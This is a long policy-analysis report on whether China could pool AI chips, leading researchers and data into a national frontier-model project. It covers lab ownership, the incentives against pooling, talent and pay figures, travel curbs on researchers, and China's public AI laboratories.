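By the autumn, China had fewer AI chips to spare. Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek plans to use them to run its models for users and does not currently plan to train models on them. If the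 state took these chips for a national project, DeepSeek would have to limit its service or find other chips.

Leading Chinese researchers already complain that daily business leaves too little computing power for research. At a meeting of AI companies in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies were putting "massive compute" into the next generation of research while Chinese ones were "relatively stretched thin". He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent", and called even 20 percent very optimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told the same meeting that the gap "may be widening". Liu reports their remarks in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

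Lin was talking about a company working under present conditions. A pooled project would have more chips than any one Chinese company, so its chances could be better than he estimated. But overtaking the leaders is much harder than matching one of their training runs, and compute is only part of the difficulty. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, told the meeting that China was good at catching up with Western inventions and sometimes improving on them. He thought its bigger problem was a shortage of people willing to take risks on new ideas. A state project with one director and one very expensive run might make that shortage worse.

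### The merged project in *AI 2027*

The best-known description of a pooled Chinese effort is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, China's leader decides to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies begin to share information, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by an invented company, DeepCent. They move to a secure zone with a vast new data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

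In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. The collective uses almost half of that, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the Tianwan zone. Half of China's share, or 6 per cent of the world's compute, would have been about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 900,000 calculated above.

The scenario was nearly right about China's share of compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 10 per cent, but has so far been wrong about how China would use it. No merger of the leading laboratories has become public, and the companies are still building separately. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes DeepSeek's own site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028. Beijing's draft plan for a 2-trillion-yuan network would increase central control,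 but the network would span many sites and no single laboratory would be in charge. In the scenario, Tianwan already has enough power in 2026 for the world's largest cluster, whereas the real buildings at Horinger use less than a fifth as much power as Colossus 2.

The merger could still happen, but later than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, found that AI had advanced at 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, events dated to mid-2026 would happen in the first half of 2027. Political decisions may not follow the pace of the technology, but six months without a merger is weak evidence that there will never be one.

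Pooling is also not enough for China to catch up in the AI 2027 scenario. DeepCent is about six months behind when the merger begins, and it then falls further behind in research methods because its models are weaker. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal an American model. AI 2027 assumes that China concentrates its resources more than it actually has, but still treats theft as necessary for the project to compete.

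### How far behind China's companies are without pooling

China's separate companies seem to be closer to the frontier than DeepCent is in the scenario. Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which is a fair guide to China's position because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, put the lag of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months in June. The same method gave a lag of almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 at the end of 2024.

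The measured gap depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with published questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

This closeness may also depend partly on the American companies. Anthropic attributes it to Chinese talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in making this argument. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic claims, it lets Chinese companies follow the leaders cheaply, but it would be less help to a national project trying to overtake them.

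The measured gaps all leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so China is probably further behind than these measurements suggest.

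## Why AI companies would resist pooling

China's AI companies have come within months of the American leaders while competing hard with one another. Their owners would lose money or control if the state pooled the companies' chips and researchers. The owners would lose something under any form of pooling, but their consent matters less for a rental network than for a merged laboratory.

### Who owns the leading laboratories

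WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces who owned shares in five independent Chinese developers of frontier models on 6 August 2026. It treats Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent separately, as established platforms, but two of them are among the five developers' shareholders.

| Company | Who controls it | Technology companies with stakes | Government stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | Tencent | 0.28% |
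| Moonshot | Founder Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | Tencent, Alibaba | 18.1% |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Meituan | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Co-founder Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent | Not stated |
| StepFun | Unclear until it files a new share register | Tencent | Shanghai state investors, size unknown |

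Eighteen government bodies together hold 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Chinese operating company, and the largest holder among them is the national pension fund, with 7.4 per cent. These stakes are indirect. None of the company's 13 direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen traced each fund and partnership back to its own investors. The state's share of the whole group may differ, because the figure doesn't cover the holding company abroad.

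These stakes give Beijing little power as a shareholder to order pooling. Moonshot's government investors are scattered across the country and hold their shares through funds, while Yang has a majority. At DeepSeek, a national AI fund holds the only outside voting shares, but Liang can easily outvote it. The state would have to use its powers as a government or persuade the founders.

### How DeepSeek took outside money

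DeepSeek would be an obvious choice to lead a national project, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has worked hard to keep it independent. He funded the company from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. ChinaTalk's 2024 interview *Deepseek* described it as the only one of seven leading model start-ups that had not raised capital. Nover, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in March 2025 that Tencent and Alibaba had tried to invest and that Liang was putting investors off. According to Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence*, he was particularly wary of government-linked investors because he did not want Beijing to appear to influence his models.

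He changed course in April 2026, as DeepSeek needed more money for computing capacity and staff. Early reports suggested that the state would lead the investment. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) named the government's main chip investment fund as lead investor, while *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) named the national AI fund.

Neither fund led the round that closed in June. The finance site 金融界 lists the final contributions in *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). Of about 51 billion yuan, Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The national AI fund put in 0.98 billion, less than 2 per cent, and the chip fund is not listed. WireScreen reports that the commercial investors accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell for five years.

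DeepSeek began raising a second round in July, with a target of 50 billion yuan. Liang reportedly paused the round in anger after minutes of his four-hour meeting with investors leaked, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. By October it had resumed, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put it at 80 billion yuan or more.

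The round ended in November, when 31 investors, some of them from the first round, took a combined 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's value after the deal at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $92 billion. DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, but earlier reports put the amount at about 105.5 billion yuan, which is consistent with the stake and valuation.

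State-owned companies contributed much more this time. China Mobile provided 7.7 per cent of the money and China Telecom 2.9 per cent, together about 11 billion yuan, or eleven times what the national AI fund had invested in June. The two operators would also run most of the sites in Beijing's draft plan for a national network of AI data centres.

But the money gave them little influence. According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, an article from a Shanghai financial newspaper (杨, 2026), all 31 invested through a partnership managed by a company that is 99 per cent owned by Liang. Most investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not let it invest through such a structure. If Liang bought none of the new shares, his stake fell from 82 to about 67 per cent, still a comfortable majority.

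A founder who can turn investors away will not give up his company for money alone, but chips might persuade him. Lin writes that DeepSeek had come to prefer state-backed investors who could provide computing capacity over those who could offer only money. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. That is about 1 per cent of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, so the state could easily offer more.

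### What a company would give up

Chip owners give up the least by joining a rental network. They earn money from idle chips and keep the rest, though they may regret renting out the idle ones if their own demand suddenly rises.

If the state decides who gets chips, the companies it passes over lose income from inference. DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that its R1 model could bring in $562,027 a day and make a profit of 545 per cent on its running costs. Prices have fallen since, but Liang told investors that sales to businesses might still reach a few hundred million dollars in 2026. A company that waits a year for chips would also have to turn users away while its rivals cut prices to attract them.

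In a consortium, companies would also lose their secrets. In a translation of the leaked investor meeting published by The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang is quoted as saying that the gap between model companies is "only two things: time and cost". He has not confirmed the leak. A joint training run would remove both advantages, because every member would receive the model on the same day and learn how the others save money. The company with the best methods would lose the most by joining, but the consortium would also need it most. Weaker companies would be much keener to join.

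Some researchers might also leave a merged laboratory. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek tries to limit assigned work to half of its researchers' time and lets them spend the rest on their own projects if it has chips to spare. Liang thinks good ideas need that freedom. A state director with one enormous training run to finish would find it hard to offer the same.

Companies that joined a consortium or a merged laboratory could lose foreign customers too. Tech.co notes that Italy, Australia and Taiwan have already banned DeepSeek's models. Openly working on a state project would give other governments a reason to impose similar bans. Lin recommends that the United States concentrate its restrictions on the Chinese companies most closely tied to the state, judged partly by their government contracts and the affiliations of their staff. If Washington took that advice, a company that joined a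 national project could face sanctions it had so far avoided.

Shareholders would also object. Zhipu and MiniMax have traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, and MiniMax raised another HK$16 billion in July. A merger would take away the most valuable part of the business their investors bought into. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai and would then face similar pressure. The companies have less American investment to lose, because the US has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Lazarus reports that in April 2026 Chinese planners also told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get clearance before accepting American money.

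### Two rivals and one training run

Companies could refuse to pool their chips even when pooling would leave all of them better off. Suppose companies A and B each earn 10 billion yuan a year. If both put half their chips into a joint training run, they get a better model than either could build alone, and each earns 13 billion. If only A contributes, the joint model is mediocre and A no longer has enough chips to serve its customers, many of whom move to B. A then earns 4 billion and B earns 15 billion. These amounts are invented, but the argument holds for any amounts ranked in the same order.

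| | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | A earns 13, B earns 13 | A earns 4, B earns 15 |
| A holds back | A earns 15, B earns 4 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

Company A earns more by holding back whatever company B does: 15 instead of 13 if B contributes, and 10 instead of 4 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both hold back and earn 10 each, although they would earn 13 each if both contributed.

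An enforceable contract that took effect only when both had signed could solve this problem, because neither could end up contributing alone. Each would choose between 13 and 10, so both would sign. Such a contract suits chips, which inspectors can count, but not ideas, because A's best engineers could keep their latest methods to themselves even if A handed over all the promised chips. Rivals can at least make promises about hiring, which is easier to see. DeepSeek reportedly made its investors pledge not to recruit its employees (GMT Eight, *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*, 2026).

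The state could also pay companies to contribute. With a payment of 3 billion yuan, A would earn 16 billion if both companies contributed, more than the 15 billion it would earn by holding back while B contributed. But A would earn only 7 billion if it contributed alone, so it would still hold back unless it trusted B to contribute. With a payment above 6 billion, A would earn more by contributing, whatever B did. Fines for holding back would have to be just as large, and although they would cost the state nothing, the companies would be joining unwillingly.

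A cheaper method would be to deny the joint model to any company that held back. Suppose this lowered the reward for holding back while the other contributes from 15 to 11. Each company would then prefer to contribute if it expected the other to do so, and would hold back only for fear of contributing alone. The state could remove that fear by promising slightly more than 6 billion to any company that contributed alone. If both companies believed the promise, both would contribute and the state would never have to pay. The method would not work if the partners released the joint model openly, because a company that had held back could download it.

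Shared ownership could also help, but the existing stakes are too small. Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two rounds, which comes to roughly 4 per cent of the company. In the example, A would need to own more than 22 per cent of B before it preferred to contribute when B did, and even then it would hold back if it expected B to hold back. Tencent therefore has good reason to keep its own chips, even though it can profit from DeepSeek's success.

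### Price wars and provincial champions

The real companies have more rivals than A and B do, and little reason to trust them. Chinese commentators call their competition *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning that it is so intense that it exhausts everyone and leaves no one much better off. Lin writes that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 per cent. The companies also hire away one another's researchers.

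Provincial governments add to the rivalry. Lin says more than thirty of them are backing AI companies in the hope of producing the next DeepSeek. Anhui's development plan openly cites competition between regions as the reason for its AI investments. Officials who have funded data centres and a local AI company would want something in return for handing either to a project in another province.

However, the provinces' loyalties are more mixed than Lin suggests. Moonshot is a Beijing company, but WireScreen found that Shenzhen's finance bureau owns 2.7 per cent of it and Yangzhou's city government owns 1 per cent. Officials whose governments own shares in a laboratory elsewhere might be happy to see it get more chips.

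In 2025 Beijing began a campaign urging industries, including AI, to compete on quality instead of price. DeepSeek's latest price cut suggests that the campaign has had little effect in AI. If the government struggles to stop companies undercutting one another, it will probably find it harder to make them share their most valuable equipment. But it has not used its full powers to stop the price cutting, unlike when it cancelled Ant Group's share sale.

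The number of AI companies is growing. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, compares the entry of the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build their own language models. In October, Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported that a former core engineer on Tencent's Hunyuan models was raising money for a start-up. Each new company needs chips and would be another owner for the state to win over.

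### Whether the rivalry wastes chips

Liang himself thinks China has too many developers. In the leaked transcript, he says that the United States has perhaps three companies building foundation models, while China has far more, all doing the same thing and spreading resources thin. He expects low profits to drive out all but three or four. Liang has an interest in this forecast, since DeepSeek would presumably be one of the survivors, but the duplication is real. If six companies each test the same idea on 5,000 chips, they tie up 30,000 chips for a result that one company could have obtained with 5,000 and shared.

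Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that having many AI companies is a strength for China. One or two can fail badly without China losing its place near the frontier, and good models come from unexpected places. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Zhipu came out of a university. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. A planner choosing a national champion in 2023 would probably have overlooked DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

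Several separate companies are also harder for other countries to stop than one laboratory. The US had placed Zhipu on a restriction list by February 2025, but DeepSeek and Moonshot kept advancing, and Zhipu itself has stayed close to the frontier. A merged laboratory would give foreign governments a single target for sanctions, spying or sabotage, and it would depend on one director's judgement.

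Rivalry between AI companies is more valuable when they try different things. Suppose six laboratories each have a 20 per cent chance of discovering an important new method this year. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 per cent, which a merged laboratory would have to match. But if all six follow the same leads, their combined chance is close to 20 per cent, and merging them would barely reduce the chance of a discovery.

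The evidence on whether competition helps Chinese AI is mixed. Yao Shunyu's remark that China is best at catching up with Western inventions suggests that many companies are pursuing the same ideas. Lin agrees that competition leads companies to favour efficiency and quick deployment and neglect long-term research. But competition under a chip shortage has also pushed companies to make models cheap to run, and a laboratory with first claim on the country's chips would be under much less pressure to do so.

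The case for concentrating computing power will get stronger as training runs grow. Six companies can test different ideas while each has enough chips for a competitive model, but by 2028 a single frontier run could need most of the computing power in China. Liang's three or four survivors would be a compromise between six companies and one. If they somehow evenly split all of the 2.7 million H100e likely to be in China at the end of 2026, each would have between 700,000 and 900,000, roughly what xAI or Anthropic had a year earlier. The price war could therefore concentrate some computing power without state intervention, though perhaps too slowly.

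### What the companies already share

The same companies that guard their chips give away many of their finished models. DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang, the founder, expects to keep releasing models this way, even the most advanced ones. When one company pays for a training run and releases the model, every other company in China can use it without repeating the run.

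Releasing models for free makes commercial sense. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs its model on the company's own machines, but many businesses would rather pay DeepSeek to run it for them. Free models also attract developers abroad who might not trust a closed Chinese service. Lin cites a study in which Chinese open-weight models accounted for 17.1 per cent of model downloads worldwide, compared with 15.9 per cent for American ones. He attributes their spread to Chinese companies competing to survive at home, not to government orders.

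Companies also share methods through published papers, and they share some of the work of making domestic chips usable. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, and that larger companies needed them more because DeepSeek could get some restricted chips. Each company that runs a large model on Ascends helps Huawei find faults in its software, and later users benefit from the fixes. This shared work would also make it easier for the state to combine the companies' clusters if it ever tried.

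Investment is the closest these companies come to sharing chips. Tencent and Alibaba rent out computing capacity as well as building models, so a laboratory they back can become a customer of their data centres. 杨 reports that some of the internet platforms in DeepSeek's latest funding round plan to do business with it. DeepSeek has in turn invested in its own suppliers. It put about 175 million yuan into the share sale of CXMT, the memory maker on which Huawei's future chips depend, according to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026). That is far too little to pay for a memory factory, but it gives DeepSeek a small stake in CXMT's success.

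None of this puts several companies' chips to work on one model. A laboratory that rents chips from Tencent still competes for them with Tencent's researchers. The companies also keep their private data and unreleased work to themselves. A downloaded model does not include the text that its developer paid people to write or label, or a list of failed experiments, so rivals may repeat those experiments. Rivals also usually see a new model only after its developer has begun work on the next one.

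A secret national laboratory might have to give up even this limited sharing. Open release helps American companies as well as Chinese ones, and officials who had spent a large part of the country's computing power on one model would be reluctant to publish it. If the project absorbed DeepSeek and Moonshot and kept their work closed, Chinese companies outside it would lose some of their best free models.

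## Bringing researchers and data together

A national project would need people who know how to train a frontier model, as well as chips. By one common measure, more of the world's leading AI researchers now work in China than in any other country. But very few of them have led a large training run, and most of those few work for rival companies.

### How many leading researchers work in China

Analysts often measure AI talent by counting authors at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, which accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. The Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, sampled authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences. In 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors in total, from the December 2025 conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports most of the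 earlier figures in this table.

| Conference | Authors with a first degree from China | Authors working in China | Authors working in the US | Share of Chinese graduates who stayed in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | About a third |
| 2022 | Nearly half | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| 2025 | Half | 37% | 32% | 68% |

The pattern was similar at another leading conference, where mainland China and Hong Kong together produced more than half of the papers and the United States about 32 per cent, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

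These counts probably overstate China's strength relative to America's. The Economist points out that Chinese academics need conference papers to win promotion and Chinese companies publish much of their work, while many of America's best researchers have joined laboratories that keep theirs secret. The counts therefore omit an OpenAI engineer who no longer publishes. They are good evidence that China has many trained people, but weaker evidence of how many could build a frontier model.

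Young researchers are the most likely to return from abroad. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. But Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States and only ten were in China. The two results would be consistent if most returnees are new graduates choosing a first job and established researchers tend to stay abroad.

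A state project could therefore expect few recruits from the American laboratories, although those few can matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, founded Moonshot. ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui to leave Google DeepMind and lead ByteDance's AI work.

DeepSeek depends less on foreign training. In the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart studied the researchers behind the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. This is hard to reconcile with Johnston and Zegart's finding that only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. But the two groups may differ,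 and a researcher can spend a year at a foreign university without taking a degree there.

### Why a few hundred people matter

A frontier model takes a few hundred people to build. DeepSeek's seven papers have 356 authors in all, and the 31 named on all seven stayed through to V4, which came out in April 2026.

Even fewer people can direct the work. A headhunter quoted in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a feature by the technology outlet 36Kr on 华尔街见闻, thought about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. This is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. When ByteDance began recruiting core researchers in earnest in 2024, its list of targets had a few hundred names.

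Other recruiters' figures support that number. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter who believes that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training. According to the 36Kr feature, 10 to 20 people at each large company earn more than 10 million yuan. If all dozen companies had that many, the total would be 120 to 240. High pay is only a rough sign that somebody can lead a training run, and these figures are impressions from recruiters, who profit from scarcity. Still, they suggest the true number is in the low hundreds.

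These researchers are valuable mainly for what they have learned from failed experiments. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe". It includes how large to make the model, how to mix the data, and which settings to change halfway through training. Published papers leave much of it out. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing time, sometimes more than 100 million, so someone who already knows which ideas fail can save a company several times her annual salary in a month. After Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, ByteDance's image and video models improved quickly.

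A team also depends on its shared code. The programs that divide a model among chips, restart a run after a failure and test the result were usually developed for one company's cluster. If engineers from Alibaba and Moonshot joined the same laboratory, they would have to choose one company's code, and the engineers from the other company would spend months learning it. They would probably lose even more time on Huawei's chips, because the standard software is less reliable there.

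Building trust between researchers takes longer than writing code. When a training run starts to go wrong, someone has to admit a mistake early, and someone else has to decide whether to throw away a week of work. People do this more readily with colleagues they know. This is harder in larger groups, because n people form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to consult each other. A core team of 31 has 465 pairs, while six such teams in one laboratory would have 17,205. No one would talk to everyone, but a director would need layers of managers to replace conversations that a small team can have over lunch.

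Researchers also need time and spare chips for ideas of their own, as DeepSeek's founder believes.

### Ways to assemble a team

The state could borrow researchers through secondment, with each company lending people for a year or two and keeping them on its payroll. Companies would accept this more readily than losing staff permanently. But they would have a strong incentive to send their second-best people, who would learn rivals' methods and bring them back. A year in a shared office would expose far more than job interviews, where, according to 36Kr, technical secrets now leak most often as candidates describe how their current team works.

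A permanent national laboratory would avoid divided loyalties, but it would have to hire people whom companies are competing to keep. Core engineers at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot with three to five years' experience now commonly earn 10 million yuan a year or more in cash and shares. ChinaTechNews reports that recruiters told the outlet Tech Planet a senior DeepSeek researcher would not consider less than 20 million. A few people at the top receive more than 100 million.

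Pay has risen for students too. Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* (2026) describes pay packages of several million yuan for new doctoral graduates of Peking and Tsinghua universities. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba pay some doctoral interns 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half a month's pay two years ago.

China could easily afford these salaries. Paying 200 people 20 million yuan each would cost 4 billion yuan a year, about 1 per cent of the average yearly spending in Beijing's draft plan for AI data centres. But pay scales limit what public institutions can offer. The Qiming Plan, a state programme for bringing researchers home, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan, research grants and help with housing. Those salaries are less than a tenth of what a core engineer earns at a company. A special pay scale would let the laboratory offer competitive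 salaries, but it would annoy professors elsewhere, and companies would probably raise their own offers in response.

The state can offer researchers some benefits that companies lack. 36Kr describes a doctoral student who was ready to join one Shanghai start-up until another, with university ties, offered a job that came with a university teaching post. Officials can also arrange residence permits in Beijing and Shanghai, which give families access to better schools. These benefits are likely to attract young researchers and people with children more than people who want to found a company.

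Merging existing teams would keep people working with at least some of their old colleagues, but Tencent's experience in 2026 was discouraging. In late July it combined its language-model unit with its image and video unit under Yao Shunyu. By November, a chief research scientist had resigned less than nine months after joining, and the former head of one of the merged units was leaving. The merger may not have caused either departure, since ByteDance's Seed laboratory lost nearly 70 technical specialists in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent, without a comparable merger.

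Mergers can also succeed. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model that December. But both laboratories already belonged to Google, and their staff held shares in the same company. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team merged, they would have to agree on whose shares their researchers would hold before they could decide which code to use.

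Giving one existing team more chips would be the easiest course, because nobody would have to move. DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept most of their core staff through a year in which more than 100 senior people left the big internet companies. Either could put another 100,000 chips to use with a team that already works together. The state would lose the chance to combine six companies' recipes, but it would avoid damaging the team it most needed. It could add people later, a few at a time. Taking them from ByteDance might do the least harm, since an employee told 36Kr that its Seed unit keeps two similar teams in its most important research areas in case a rival hires one away.

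### Limits on travel

The government has begun to treat leading AI researchers as strategically important. In 2025, officials told founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Tighter controls began at DeepSeek early in 2026 and had spread to other companies by May. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers were asking top engineers to hand over their passports.

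ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that founders, executives and researchers on an official list need approval before going abroad. China has long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Officials now also apply them to private firms, and have begun choosing people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer.

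The limits widened in September. State Council rules that took effect on the 15th allow officials to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on technology exports and could endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site that relayed the report, notes that this is not a general ban and that the number of families affected is unclear.

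These limits stop researchers from moving abroad, but they don't gather them at one government site. They could still help a national project. Officials decide case by case which researchers matter, so they must by now have a fairly good list of the people the project would want. The limits also make it harder for those people to escape a project they dislike by leaving the country.

The travel controls are likely to make recruitment harder. Someone finishing a doctorate at Stanford must now consider that a job at DeepSeek could mean asking permission to attend a conference or visit friends. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers in China may also decide to leave earlier, before they are important enough to be on the list. China would lose expertise as well as numbers, since the 80 DeepSeek authors who have spent time at American institutions are the most cited group in Johnston and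 Zegart's study. Most of them now live in China. The 2025 NeurIPS figures predate the main controls, so they cannot show whether the controls have led fewer researchers to return.

### What the public laboratories have built

China already has state-backed AI laboratories that could host a national project, and in 2021 some of them were ahead of the companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, though it used only a fraction of them at a time. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model trained on 2,048 of Huawei's early Ascend chips.

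Companies have since taken the lead, partly with people from the laboratories. Tang Jie, who led the work on WuDao, founded Zhipu. Much of the Beijing Academy's most useful work is now on shared tools, including software for running models on different makers' chips. The United States added the academy to a trade blacklist in March 2025, which would complicate foreign business for any company that moved its research there.

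The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has come closest to matching the companies in scale. In February 2026 it released an open-weight model with a trillion parameters for scientific work. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), the model has 512 "experts", separate groups of parameters, and uses eight at a time, or about 22 billion parameters. The laboratory's report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), describes training on more than 100 specialised tasks in chemistry, biology, materials and earth science.

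Moonshot had released a general model of the same size, Kimi K2, seven months earlier. The Shanghai laboratory had also built its previous science model, Intern-S1, on Alibaba's Qwen3. This was a sensible use of public money, because the laboratory could concentrate on science without paying to teach a model ordinary language. It also suggests that the laboratory depends on companies for general models, whereas a national project would need companies to depend on the laboratory for them.

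A public laboratory might be more useful as a host than as the leader. Alibaba would be reluctant to bring its engineers and data to a Tencent building, but might accept a neutral site. The Shanghai laboratory's researchers also have rare experience of making four types of chip work on one model. Hiring also seems to be getting a little easier. In the autumn Liu Jing, who had led the later stages of training for Baidu's Ernie models, left for the Zhongguancun Academy, a publicly funded institute in Beijing.

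### Which data a frontier model needs

China has a great deal of its own data, and US export controls cannot keep it from using them. But the data that officials could collect most easily are mostly not the kind that frontier developers need more of.

| Kind of data | What it gives a frontier model | Is it scarce now? | Could the state pool it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Language and general knowledge | Good new text is | Little need: developers collect it themselves |
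| Government records | Detail on law, land, health and public services | No | Yes, by order |
| Companies' user data | Examples of what people ask and where models fail | Yes | With difficulty: rivals hold it and privacy law covers it |
| Industrial data | Skill in particular industries | Not for general models | In part, through state-owned firms |
| Work by paid experts | Hard problems with reliable answers | Yes | It could pay for new work |
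| Text made by models | Practice problems and worked solutions | Only if compute is | Little need: a project can make its own |

Public text supplies most of what a model learns in pre-training. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Pooling this text would add little, because every large Chinese developer has collected much the same web pages. The main exception is Chinese writing inside closed apps such as Tencent's WeChat, which outside developers cannot easily copy.

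Developers now have a shorter supply of hard problems for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at them. DeepSeek's method for R1 compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem 99 per cent of the time, the chance that 16 attempts all succeed is 0.99¹⁶, or 85 per cent, so the problem is usually a waste of computing time. As models improve, developers must keep replacing old problems with harder ones.

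A state could buy many such problems. Paying 10,000 engineers, doctors and mathematicians 300 yuan an hour for 500 hours each would cost 1.5 billion yuan, less than half the salaries of the 200 researchers above. Making sure the problems were good would be harder. Officials with a target for the number of problems would tend to get easy ones, or ones with wrong answers, and only the people training the model could tell which were worth having.

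User data would also help improve AI agents. Records of a programmer correcting an agent show where it fails on real work, and no web page contains them. The best records in China belong to the companies whose products people use most. Researchers in a pooled project could learn much more from ByteDance's and Alibaba's records together than from either company's alone, but each company would be especially reluctant to show its records to the other.

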